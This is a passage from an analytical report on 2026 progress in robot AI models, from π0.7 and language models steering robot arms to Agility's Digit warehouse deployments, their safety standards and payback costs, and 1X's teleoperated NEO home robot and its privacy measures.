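π0.7 takes the labelling further. Each recording carries its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. At work, the robot always requests quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. Ai and colleagues tested the value of these labels on laundry data, training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, with and without labels. With labels, the models kept improving as worse recordings came in. Without them, extra data could make a model worse. Failed attempts, which robots produce in large numbers, had become useful.

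### Eighteen months of models on similar arms

| Model | Date | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | One network trained on data from many kinds of robot | Tested mostly in places similar to its training data |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | Data from about 104 homes | Tidied bedrooms and cleaned kitchens in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| π0.6 and π\*0.6 | November 2025 | π\*0.6 also learned from its own attempts | Folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
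| Holson's challenges | December 2025 | The latest model, with extra training for each task | 52% average success |
| Memory system | March 2026 | Added short-term and long-term memory | Tasks lasting more than ten minutes |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Labelled data, and pictures of the next goal | Often over 90% on tasks in its training data, 60–80% on new ones |
| Unnamed latest model | October 2026 | Outside companies can train it on their own data | No success rates published |

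The home results for π0.5 and π0.6 come from Rivière and Denain. They also report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% of the time at folding harder items such as jeans.

These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. Ai and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran older and newer models on the same robots. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, π0.7 followed instructions much more often than π0.5 or π0.6. It also did better when told to do the opposite of what the training data showed, such as putting rubbish in the dish tub and dishes in the bin. The older models tended to do what the data showed instead.

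The work needed for each task also fell. In December 2025, each of Holson's challenges needed its own training. Turning a sock inside out took 176 demonstrations, or around eight hours of data, according to journalist Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Four months later, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich, turn a shirt inside out and drive through a door about as well as models trained for each task alone. Those tasks were in its training data, so this is evidence that one network can hold many skills, not that it can learn new ones.

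The most informative experiment tested whether a skill learned on some robots would transfer to another. Figure does not appear to have published a test of this kind. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data mostly on light arms. It then had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which it had no laundry data. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice across different robots, tried the same task on the UR5e for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80%. π0.7 also used a vertical grip suited to the bigger arms, whereas operators of the light arms had often tilted the gripper.

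The software tied with skilled operators, but they were new to the UR5e and would probably have improved with practice. The tie therefore doesn't quite point to the robot's body as the remaining limit, as it otherwise would under the teleoperation test described earlier. The result does make new hardware less of a setback, because a company could collect demonstrations on cheap arms that are easy to steer and reuse them on machines that can lift more.

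π0.7 can also learn a long task from spoken instructions. It could not cook a sweet potato when simply asked to, but it could follow a person who talked it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the air fryer. Ai and colleagues then used the recorded instructions to train a planning network that gave the steps itself. The robot did about as well without the coach, and nobody had to steer it through the new task.

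Ai and colleagues admit it is hard to say which tasks were truly new. They had not deliberately collected data on air fryers, for example, but similar appliances appeared in human videos and outside datasets. So the 60–80% range is probably too high for a task that resembles nothing in the training data.

### Results from other laboratories

Google DeepMind has made gains similar to Physical Intelligence's, which makes Physical Intelligence's more convincing. DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, transferred skills among two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. Rivière and Denain report that it also plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer's front panel, and kept working when researchers disturbed the robot.

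The American start-up Generalist has focused on the amount of training data. In November 2025 it reported training on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling, with prediction errors falling along a regular curve as the data grew. This result is similar to Figure's later one with Index and has the same weakness. In August 2026, Generalist's GEN-1.5 and a model from the start-up Skild each learned a task from a single human demonstration. When GEN-1.5 had to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper first without being told to.

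The Toyota Research Institute ran the most careful comparison. It tested a pretrained model, adapted to each task, against models trained on a single task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. The pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. The large number of trials matters because most robot tests are small. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts could have a true success rate from about 70% to 97%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is reliable enough to be useful.

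### What robots can do, task by task

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks for Epoch AI, choosing the best robot for each task regardless of the robot's shape. The last column of the table adds later results.

| Grade in February 2026 | Tasks | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Cooking simple meals; assembling IKEA furniture | π0.7 peeled vegetables and sliced a courgette, preparation that people had done for earlier cooking robots |
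| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | π0.7 replaced a bag in an indoor bin and used an air fryer and a toaster |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | Figure sorted packages at nearly human speed and did chores in 30 unfamiliar homes |
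| Pilot | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food | – |
| Production | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; underwater navigation | – |

Package sorting has probably progressed most, since speed was its main weakness in February. In taking out the rubbish, a robot has now been shown removing a bag from an indoor bin, which none had been shown to do before. A robot still has to tie the bag and carry it outside in one go. Cooking has not improved enough for a better grade, which would require robots to make whole meals and learn new recipes from a few examples.

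The grades show that robots reach customers first for narrow tasks. In two examples, the buyer gives up generality in exchange for reliability. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. Those towels were simple and uniform, unlike a family's laundry. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stores and picks warehouse goods, works at close to human speed, but behind a barrier and in compartments laid out to suit it.

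### Why robots have no equivalent of the web

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots need recordings that pair camera images with motor movements, and hardly anyone had a reason to make those before robot companies did. *π0* (2024) argues that this shortage is a reason to build general models, because they can also learn from other tasks, other robots and material that involves no robot.

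GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading at normal speed gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading all of that text would take roughly 15 million hours. If one operator can record 1,500 hours of robot data a year, recording 15 million hours would take 10,000 operators a full year, each with a robot. An hour of video holds far more raw information than an hour of reading, but most of it is repetitive.

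Companies fill the gap in several ways. Teleoperation gives the most exact data because it records the motor commands, but each hour of recording needs a person and a robot. At an AGIBOT site in Shanghai, staff steered about 100 robots through mock homes, shops and workplaces, and the company released more than a million recordings covering over 200 tasks.

Workers wearing cameras or sensors can record their work at normal speed and without a robot. Nature Will (2026), a San Francisco start-up, says it trained its hand-control model on more than a million hours of first-person recordings. At the rate Figure reported in November, its Index app would collect 15 million hours in about four months, so the quantity of human video is no longer the main problem. Video still doesn't show how hard a person squeezed or which motor commands would have the same effect. Some researchers have people use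 a handheld gripper instead of their bare hands, so that the recording at least matches the robot's hand.

Robots can also use world models, which are networks that predict what a scene will look like next and can learn from ordinary video and pictures. π0.7 uses one to generate a picture of the near future, such as a hand on a fridge door, and then finds movements that lead there. This was critical when researchers told the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, because all its training data showed food moving from the fridge to the microwave. But a picture of a gripped handle contains no more information about force than a video does.

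Fleets of working robots could eventually produce the most data. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours a year, including failures, which π0.7's labels make useful. But variety matters more than hours. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, performance on new tasks fell much more than when they removed a random fifth. Data from a thousand robots loading the same sheet metal would therefore help far less than the same number of hours of varied work. A company needs robots in many different places, which is hard to arrange before they are good enough to sell.

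### Language models that steer robots themselves

Since September 2026, general language models have offered a possible way round the data problem. In July they had looked very poor at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested several models from Anthropic and other companies on a simulated arm. The best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks, compared with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised robot model. None could get a simulated Unitree G1 to stand up. Balancing the G1 in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the language models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

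OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra. In a test by the independent evaluator Robocurve, Astra put a block into a bowl 95% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had Astra use a real two-armed robot to put a named object into the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes when it controlled the arms from camera images. A more traditional program that Astra wrote succeeded in 30% because it did not account for odd shapes such as clamps.

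Progress continued through the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models write code to drive a simulated G1, while a separate controller keeps it upright. Each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. Both models drove the same simulated body, so the whole gain came from the change of model.

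All nine models in that test drove the robot through a warehouse without touching a package, and GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano perfectly. None of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model managed to put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. As in Epoch AI's assessment, moving around was much easier than handling objects.

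Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index of relative capability, which measures the odds that the best system beats π0. Those odds rose more than ninefold in three months, against 2.4-fold in the previous year, and had reached 104 to 1 by November. If these are ordinary odds, the best system went from beating π0 about 92% of the time to about 99%. Two language models now lead Playground's ranking. On five tests that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

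Model rankings can depend on which tasks a test includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined Astra's brief lead on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra did best on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging digits into the largest possible number, while specialised robot models were better at precise movements. In late November, Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reported that the newest Astra and Fable models both scored zero for handling objects on Robots' Last Exam, a test based on real jobs such as making milk tea and working a till.

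Cost and speed also keep these models out of workplaces. In another Robocurve test, Astra took a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright with real arms and succeeded in five of ten attempts. Robocurve then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With the same model and arms, the time fell to four minutes, all ten attempts succeeded, and the average computing cost dropped from $164 to under $13. That is still around $190 an hour.

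In the short run, it seems more likely that a large model will plan and a small, fast one will move the arm. Berman and colleagues tried this in July, with MolmoAct moving the arm. On familiar tasks, every language model they tested made MolmoAct perform worse by overriding good movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, the strongest models helped a little. Later language models may be better at supervising MolmoAct, since they are much better at moving the arm themselves.

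### Is software the only limit?

Physical Intelligence's founders think a lack of intelligence has held robots back much more than hardware has, and Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg argue this in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. The results above mostly support them. Robots with two-jawed grippers and no touch sensors in them went from doing tasks in familiar rooms to folding shirts on an arm for which there was no laundry data, and people steering robots can still do many things that software can't. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* also credits AI with most of the recent progress in robots.

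Rodney Brooks' main objection is that robots can't learn human dexterity from video, because video leaves out the touch sensations that guide human hands. Physical Intelligence's success on tasks involving keys and peanut butter is a good partial answer, and Holson told Scientific American that more video demonstrations seemed to make up for the lack of force sensing. A wrist camera can show that a key has stopped moving or a cloth has bunched up, which is often all the feedback a robot needs.

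It is less likely to be enough when slightly too much force does damage before anything visibly moves. When Artificial Analysis told nine language models that a dish was fragile, seven of them broke it at least once. This is weak evidence for Brooks's argument, since the robot was simulated and the models had no special training in handling, but it suggests that telling a model an object is fragile is a poor substitute for touch sensing. Figure and Tesla have put a lot of work into touch sensors, so they seem to accept part of his argument.

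Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is sceptical for a different reason. In 2025 he said that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots intelligent enough to be generally useful. He thinks that machines need to learn how the world responds to their actions, and that imitating demonstrations won't teach them this. If he is right, current software limits robots even more than the optimists believe. The gains from π0.7's world model fit his view, but Astra improved quickly without the kind of architecture he recommends.

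Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has spent much of his career on the mechanics of legs. His walking robots used springs because an impact is over before a motor can respond, so the body has to absorb it. The same problem affects arms and hands. A reducer with a ratio of N multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt from outside, by N², so at a ratio of 100 the joint resists a sudden push as if the rotor had 10,000 times its real inertia. An impact may last a few milliseconds, while π0.7 sends most robots a command every 20 milliseconds and has to allow for delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

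Software can reduce this problem by slowing the arm before contact, and faster controllers can handle part of the correction. But slowing the arm may be one reason robots took four to ten times as long as people on most of Holson's challenges. A lighter joint with a lower gear ratio would let the same software move the arm faster without hitting things as hard.

Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, raises the widest set of objections. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a Galbot robot took around 40 seconds to move each box from the shelf to a chute, though Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. The company also had to retrain the robot for every new product. Long jobs are harder still, because a robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a 50-step job only 36% of the time. The newsletter also lists durability, cost and safety, and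 concludes that solving all these problems will take many years, perhaps decades.

That forecast came out at about the same time as Astra, and software already seems to be progressing faster than it predicted. Theophile Gervet of the start-up Genesis AI had predicted that general AI companies would solve long-term planning, leaving robot companies to work on tasks of five to ten minutes. The autumn's results make this more plausible. When the article appeared, no one had announced a solution to any challenge on Holson's second list, which includes hammering a nail, catching an egg and making a bed. Figure's robot made beds in unfamiliar homes soon afterwards, though Figure does not appear to have entered the challenge.

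Software has been the main limit on which tasks a robot can do, but the body has more influence on how fast, how safely and for how many hours it can do them, which is what buyers pay for. Durability, cost and safety depend more on hardware, because a better model can't repair a worn finger or make a heavy robot fall softly. If models keep improving at their recent pace, the weaknesses of existing bodies will start to matter sooner than most makers planned.

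### Software sold without a body

On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence and Generalist both opened waiting lists for online access to their best models. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* compares this to Unitree's launch of the G1, which let researchers work on humanoid software without building a humanoid. A start-up with a good machine can now rent a model to control it. Figure, by contrast, has only talked about selling its robots and software together.

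Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers adapt the company's model to their robots. A customer uploads demonstrations, trains the model on the company's computers, tests it on a robot and uses the failures to decide what to record next. Almond, which builds a two-armed robot, had it smoothing the edges of metal spacers after four days of this process. The model usually runs in a distant data centre, and some customers had trouble with their network connections. Such trouble would be more serious for a walking robot than for an arm bolted to a bench.

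The customers' machines include kitchen robots, packing arms and a wheel loader that fills dump trucks in Utah, but few are humanoid. Rivière and Denain found that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for an industrial job. Nearly all the progress in this series came from arms mounted on tables or wheeled bases. Better general software makes humanoids more useful, but it also improves their cheaper competitors. To justify the extra cost of its legs, a humanoid still has to work in places a wheeled base can't go or do enough different jobs in a day.

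## Digit in warehouses and NEO in homes

A company can sell a humanoid robot that isn't yet capable by narrowing its job or having a person operate it remotely. Agility Robotics, an American company, narrowed the job of its robot, Digit, which mostly moves plastic boxes in warehouses. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, offers NEO to households for almost any chore, and its staff will operate the robot remotely for chores it can't yet do alone.

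### From a university laboratory to a paying customer

Agility came out of a robotics laboratory at Oregon State University in 2015, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). In *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, O'Brien (2026) reports that co-founder Jonathan Hurst, who specializes in legs, told investors the company never set out to build a machine that looks like a person. Digit has birdlike legs and simple grippers. These are enough to hold a tote, the standard plastic warehouse box, so Agility avoided the problem that has delayed Tesla's Optimus.

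GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, tried Digit in late 2023 at a site in Flowery Branch, near Atlanta, that handles orders for the clothing brand Spanx. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year contract with Agility Robotics. Agility calls this the first formal commercial deployment of humanoids, according to Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics*. GXO rents the robots, and Fortune (2024) reported a month after the signing that it was already paying monthly. Agility took about nine years to reach its first commercial contract, including less than a year between the pilot and the contract.

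At Flowery Branch, wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them off and puts them on a conveyor. According to OODA Loop, Digit also stacks containers. Agility's fleet software coordinates the handovers. The totes are similar and arrive at known places, so Digit has to transfer its skills to new objects or places very little.

Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that neither Agility nor GXO has published how many hours this took or how fast the robots work, and that Agility's investor slides list only three robots at GXO. If those three had moved 100,000 totes in one year of 250 working days, each would have moved about 133 a day, little more than two hours' work at one tote a minute. They have had more than two years, which would make the daily average lower. But Agility was still giving the same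 round figure in October 2026, so the true total may be well above it.

Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers. At one tote a minute, moving 100,000 totes would take about 1,700 hours, less than 3% of that total. Either most of the hours came from other sites, or the robots move totes more slowly than that, or the "operating" hours include a lot of waiting.

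Agility says Digit is about 98% accurate at GXO, according to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*. At one tote a minute, that would mean slightly more than one mistake an hour. Agility has not said how many of these mistakes a person has to correct.

### The customers since

The table combines the company's October release (Agility Robotics, 2026) with robot counts from Nexithon Technologies and job details from da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*.

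| Customer | Job or place | Number of Digits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXO | Totes in a Georgia warehouse | 3 | Paying since 2024; two more sites due in early 2027 |
| Schaeffler | Car-parts factories in the US | 3 by Schaeffler's count, 8 by Agility's | In use; Schaeffler is also an investor in Agility |
| Toyota Canada | Car factory | 7 under contract, 3 being installed in April | Rental contract after a pilot |
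| Amazon | Empty totes | – | Began testing in 2023 |
| Mercado Libre | Online retail | – | Deal announced |
| AGCO | Sorting and stacking parts for farm machinery | – | Pilot due in 2027 |

Three large manufacturers that Agility does not name are also paying for trial programmes. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) counts nine customer sites with Digits. But Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* describes the nine as "deployment commitments", so some sites may not have robots yet.

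The finances that Agility had to disclose before it listed its shares in November 2026 show a small business. It had sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and $174,362 in the first half of 2026, when it sold no robots. The investor Santosh Sankar shows in *Agility Robotics* (2026) that 87% of the 2025 sales came from robots that customers bought outright, and nearly two thirds came from Agility's own investors and other related parties. One investor bought five robots at $210,000 each. The sales category that includes rentals totaled $213,349, enough to rent two robots for a year at the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model. Agility must therefore have earned much less than that rate, or nothing, from most of the Digits at customers' sites.

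Agility's largest order, worth more than $300 million, is for 1,000 of its next model over three years. It comes from one related customer, which will receive rights to Agility shares as the robots go into service. The order depends on milestones Agility has yet to meet and features it has yet to deliver, and GeekWire noted that, according to the filing, the order's value is not current revenue. By November, Agility had built about ten robots of that model.

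The two extra GXO sites are better evidence than the big order. GXO has two years of results that nobody else has seen, and it wants more robots, though savings may not be its only reason. Patrick Kelleher, its chief executive, told Fortune that a quarter of warehouse staff leave each year and that GXO can't find enough people (Brady, 2026, *GXO CEO*). GXO was also running pilots with five humanoid makers. Kelleher has said that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids but expects one in a couple of years.

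### Why Digit works apart from people

Physical barriers have so far kept the current model, Digit 4, apart from employees, according to Punto Informatico. This removes part of the appeal of the human shape, because people have to stay out of the robot's area even though it can work in a building made for them.

Many industrial robot arms also work behind fences, but they are much easier to stop. An emergency button cuts the power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm where it is. If someone cuts the power to a humanoid's legs, it falls over. The next model, Digit 5, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kg. If it fell like a straight rod pivoting at the feet, it would take about 1.3 seconds to go from a lean of five degrees to the floor, and its head would land at

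v = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 m/s

or 26 km/h. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and land more gently, but someone beside it would still have very little time to move. The emergency stop could cause the injury that it exists to prevent.

A safety standard for these robots therefore has to define a safe stop differently. The robot could freeze its arms while it keeps balancing, or sit down before the power goes off. But then the battery, leg motors, joint sensors and balance software all become safety equipment, because a fault in any of them could make the robot fall during the stop. Engineers prefer safety equipment to be simple and duplicated, so that they can list the ways it might fail. Such a list is much harder to make for a neural network that controls balance.

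The robot also has to notice people early enough. Suppose it needs two seconds to sit down and a person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second. The person covers 3.2 metres in that time, and the robot could fall across another 1.8, so it must detect people at least five metres away. This is hard in a warehouse where shelves block the view. Some falls will still happen after a slip or a push, and the standard has to cover those too.

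### Where ISO 25785-1 stands

No existing standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers balancing robots at work. A proposal for a new standard, which ISO members considered, describes the gaps in the current ones. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks that arise when they move around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks and excludes machines that have to balance. ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial workplaces.

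ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have wheels or any number of legs, in workplaces closed to the public. ISO (2025) listed it as a working draft in June. A year later, ISO listed it as a committee draft that the committee was still reviewing. A wider vote and final approval normally follow. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which suggests completion in mid-2028.

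Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, possibly before the standard is published. Part 1 of the standard covers only the robot itself. A second part will cover setting it up in a particular workplace, where much of the danger depends on the layout. The draft also excludes freezers, though Kelleher told Fortune that GXO is working on humanoids for a freezer at minus 32 degrees. It doesn't cover robots in homes or robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely.

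Agility did not wait for the final text before designing Digit 5 to work among people. The robot's sensors detect people nearby, and it can go round them, stop or sit down, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. A separate safety controller triggers the response if someone comes too close. Agility also says that Digit 4 passed an independent safety assessment on a customer's production line, but that robot worked in a separate zone, so the result does not show that it can share a floor with people. Nobody outside Agility appears to have published a test of Digit 5's safety system.

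### Runtime

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, and charging time matters just as much to a warehouse. According to techAU, Digit 4 runs for two hours for every hour it charges. It can therefore work for at most 16 hours a day, so a customer needs three robots to keep two working around the clock.

Digit 5 runs for only 90 minutes but charges in nine. That raises r, the ratio of running time to charging time, to 10 and the maximum running time to almost 22 hours a day. A small battery is therefore not much of a handicap if it charges quickly, and it gives the robot less weight to carry. However, the robot has to stop work to recharge more than a dozen times a day, and it needs to do so without help each time.

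### When a Digit would pay for itself

Citing Agility's filing, Crowe reports that customers can buy Digit 5 for about $200,000, plus a $20,000 installation fee and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. They can also rent it for $8,500 a month, maintenance included, after a $25,000 fee.

The example below is for a buyer in the United States:

- **Price (P):** $220,000, including installation.
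- **Maintenance and software (M):** $36,000 a year.
- **Hours (H):** 4,000 a year, from two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. Charging takes about an hour and a half out of the 16, roughly as long as two workers' breaks, so the example ignores both.
- **Speed (v):** the same as a person's, so v = 1. This is a guess, and probably a generous one.
- **Labour (w):** $26 an hour. Sankar starts from the median American wage for this work, $18.38, and reaches $24 to $28 with taxes and benefits or an agency's fee.
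- **Supervision (s):** one attendant for every ten robots, so s = 0.1.

The yearly saving is the labour that the robot replaces, minus supervision and maintenance:

H × w × (v − s) − M = 4,000 × 26 × 0.9 − 36,000 = $57,600

The payback time is 220,000 / 57,600, or 3.8 years. That is within the five years Agility expects a robot to last, but nearly twice the two-year payback that Boston Dynamics wants for Atlas.

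The next table makes each assumption a quarter worse in turn.

| Assumption changed | Payback time |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 years |
| Speed: 75% of a person's | 7.0 years |
| Hours: 12 a day | 6.4 years |
| Labour: $19.50 an hour | 6.4 years |
| Price: $275,000 | 4.8 years |
| Maintenance: $45,000 a year | 4.5 years |
| Supervision: one attendant for eight robots | 4.0 years |

The payback time depends most on Digit's speed, which neither Agility nor GXO has published. At half human speed, the robot would take 39 years to pay for itself. Daily operating hours matter nearly as much. Digit 4's slower charging would cut them from 16 to about 12, and at a site with only one shift, payback would take 20 years. A low local wage could rule the robot out, since at $10 an hour the yearly saving is zero.

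Supervision seems to have little effect in the table only because its starting share is so small. If each attendant could look after only two robots, payback would take almost 14 years. An error rate of 2% could easily have that effect if a person had to walk over for each error.

Renting gives a worse result on the same assumptions. The robot has to work 8,500 / (26 × 0.9), or about 363 hours a month, to cover its rental fee, but two shifts provide only 333. Sankar's break-even estimate is about 330 hours, but it leaves out supervision. With supervision included, a robot working at three quarters of human speed would need 503 hours, more than Digit 4 could work in a month even if it spent all its time working and charging.

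Renting costs more, but the customer does not bear the risk that the robot wears out early. That risk may be large. Agility wrote down $2.8 million of equipment in 2025 without identifying it. Since most of the company's equipment is robots at customers' sites, Sankar suspects that it wrote off older models before their five years were up. Even in the original example, a buyer would lose money if the robot lasted only three years.

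A lower price would shorten Digit's payback time. Agility estimates that a Digit 5 will cost about $150,000 to build at launch, and hopes to reduce that to $75,000 at 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 at 10,000. The drop from $75,000 to $30,000 works out to about 24% for each doubling of yearly output. That is steeper than the 17% estimated earlier for Unitree's robot dogs, though that figure is for each doubling of total output, not yearly output. If a Digit cost $50,000 to buy and still $20,000 to install, the payback time in the example would fall to 15 months.

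### Would a simpler machine be cheaper?

For moving a steady flow of totes, a purpose-built robot would probably be cheaper than a humanoid. The website Live in the Future estimated the cost of each movement at 53 cents for a humanoid like Digit, 60 cents for a worker and 3.5 cents for a purpose-built warehouse robot from Brightpick. The last figure assumes that the Brightpick robot works every hour of the year. If it ran for the same 4,000 hours a year as the humanoid, each movement would cost about 7.6 cents, or about a seventh of the humanoid's cost.

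The humanoid's cost advantage over the worker is much less secure. The estimate assumes that the robot moves 60 totes an hour and a person moves 45. If the robot also moved 45, its cost would rise to 70 cents and the worker would be cheaper. The comparison is also uneven because picking items and moving totes are different jobs.

Agility argues that one Digit can do several jobs in an existing building. This could matter to GXO, whose work changes with its clients and which might not want to install expensive fixed machinery for a contract that lasts a few years. But the Brightpick machine rents for $1,900 a month and Digit for $8,500, so a Digit would have to replace four or five such machines to justify its fee. It could do that in a warehouse with many small jobs, none of which would keep a machine busy. Agility also wants Digit 5 to unload pallets, feed machines, sort parts and check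 quality, but so far nearly all the public evidence of regular work is of Digit moving totes.

### NEO's orders and deliveries

1X opened orders for NEO on 28 October 2025. The robot costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and buyers can reserve one with a refundable $200 deposit. It is 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body under a knitted suit. Tendons drive its joints and limit how much force it can apply by accident, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A falling NEO would release about a fifth as much energy as a falling Digit 5. That makes it much better suited to a living room, though it could still hurt a small child if it fell on one.

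1X (2026) says it sold its whole first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days, but an order required only a refundable $200 deposit. If every customer had paid only the deposit, 1X would have held about $2 million towards robots worth $200 million. The orders show that many people are curious about a home robot at this price, but not how many will pay the rest.

From the start, 1X promised the first American deliveries in 2026. Its factory in Hayward, California, began full production in April, with a stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year, but the first robots went to 1X's laboratory and to internal tests in homes. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year. In October, Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described it as available for pre-order. In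 November, smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* still referred to the first owners in the future tense and said that customers outside the United States would wait until at least 2027.

As of early December 2026, 1X does not appear to have announced a delivery of NEO to an outside household, and without deliveries NEO has not yet had a commercial release. The company has a few weeks left to keep its delivery promise, which a handful of deliveries would technically satisfy. Filling the first year's orders would take the factory a year at full capacity.

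### What reviewers saw

The best-known independent test of NEO took place in October 2025, before the robot had any customers. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters and did not see it complete any task on its own, SlashGear reports. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. In an early press test that smartmania.cz describes, apparently the same one, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

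Under the teleoperation test described earlier, this counts against the robot's body as well as its software, though the headset and the delay may also have contributed. 1X has since given NEO new water-protected hands with touch sensing and force control. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, found the hardware impressive but noted that it still needed reliable autonomy to do everyday chores.

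Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself in 2026, though not very well at first. Early owners' robots will do only basic chores alone, and 1X will initially block cooking. No independent reviewer appears to have tested a production NEO in a customer's home. Figure's own trial in 30 rented homes is better public evidence of what a humanoid can do in a home, even though Figure does not sell its robot to households.

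### Remote operators as a service

When NEO can't do a job, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who puts on a headset and controls the robot remotely to do it. 1X calls this Expert Mode and sells it as part of the product. Owners can also steer the robot themselves.

1X has not published how often it expects operators to step in, but the subscription price gives a rough upper limit. If each NEO costs 1X $20,000, the robot's full purchase price, and lasts five years, that takes $333 of the $499 monthly subscription. The remaining $166 would pay for about six and a half hours of an operator's time a month at $26 an hour, or an hour and a half a week, with nothing left for repairs or profit. At two minutes an item, an operator folding 20 pieces of laundry would use 40 of those 90 minutes.

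Ten thousand robots that each needed an hour and a half of remote operation a week would require 375 full-time operators, even if the operators were never idle. Many families would want help at the same times, such as before dinner, so 1X would need more. It could save money by hiring people in countries with low wages, but it says its operators work in the United States. A household that mainly wants clean rooms would usually do better to hire a cleaner, who works faster and saves it the price of a robot.

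The service makes more sense as a way to collect data, because each session trains the model that runs NEO. If 10,000 owners booked one hour a week, 1X would record 520,000 hours a year of a robot doing chores in 10,000 homes. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 learned from about 104 homes. But early customers have to put up with a poor robot for long enough for their sessions to improve it.

### Privacy

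The operator sees the home through cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level. 1X requires the owner to schedule and approve each session before an operator can connect, and lights around the robot's ears show a different colour while a person is in control. The software blurs people, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter.

These measures have limits. As smartmania.cz points out, blurring faces does not hide the letters on the table, and a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it. Many of the chores people would most like to hand over, such as laundry and tidying bedrooms, are in rooms they would be especially reluctant to let a stranger see.

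Børnich has described a kind of social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to supply data from their homes because 1X can't improve the robot without it. 1X promises that NEO will also work for owners who refuse to share data. If many owners refuse, the company loses much of the benefit of selling so early.

### What a sale proves about capability

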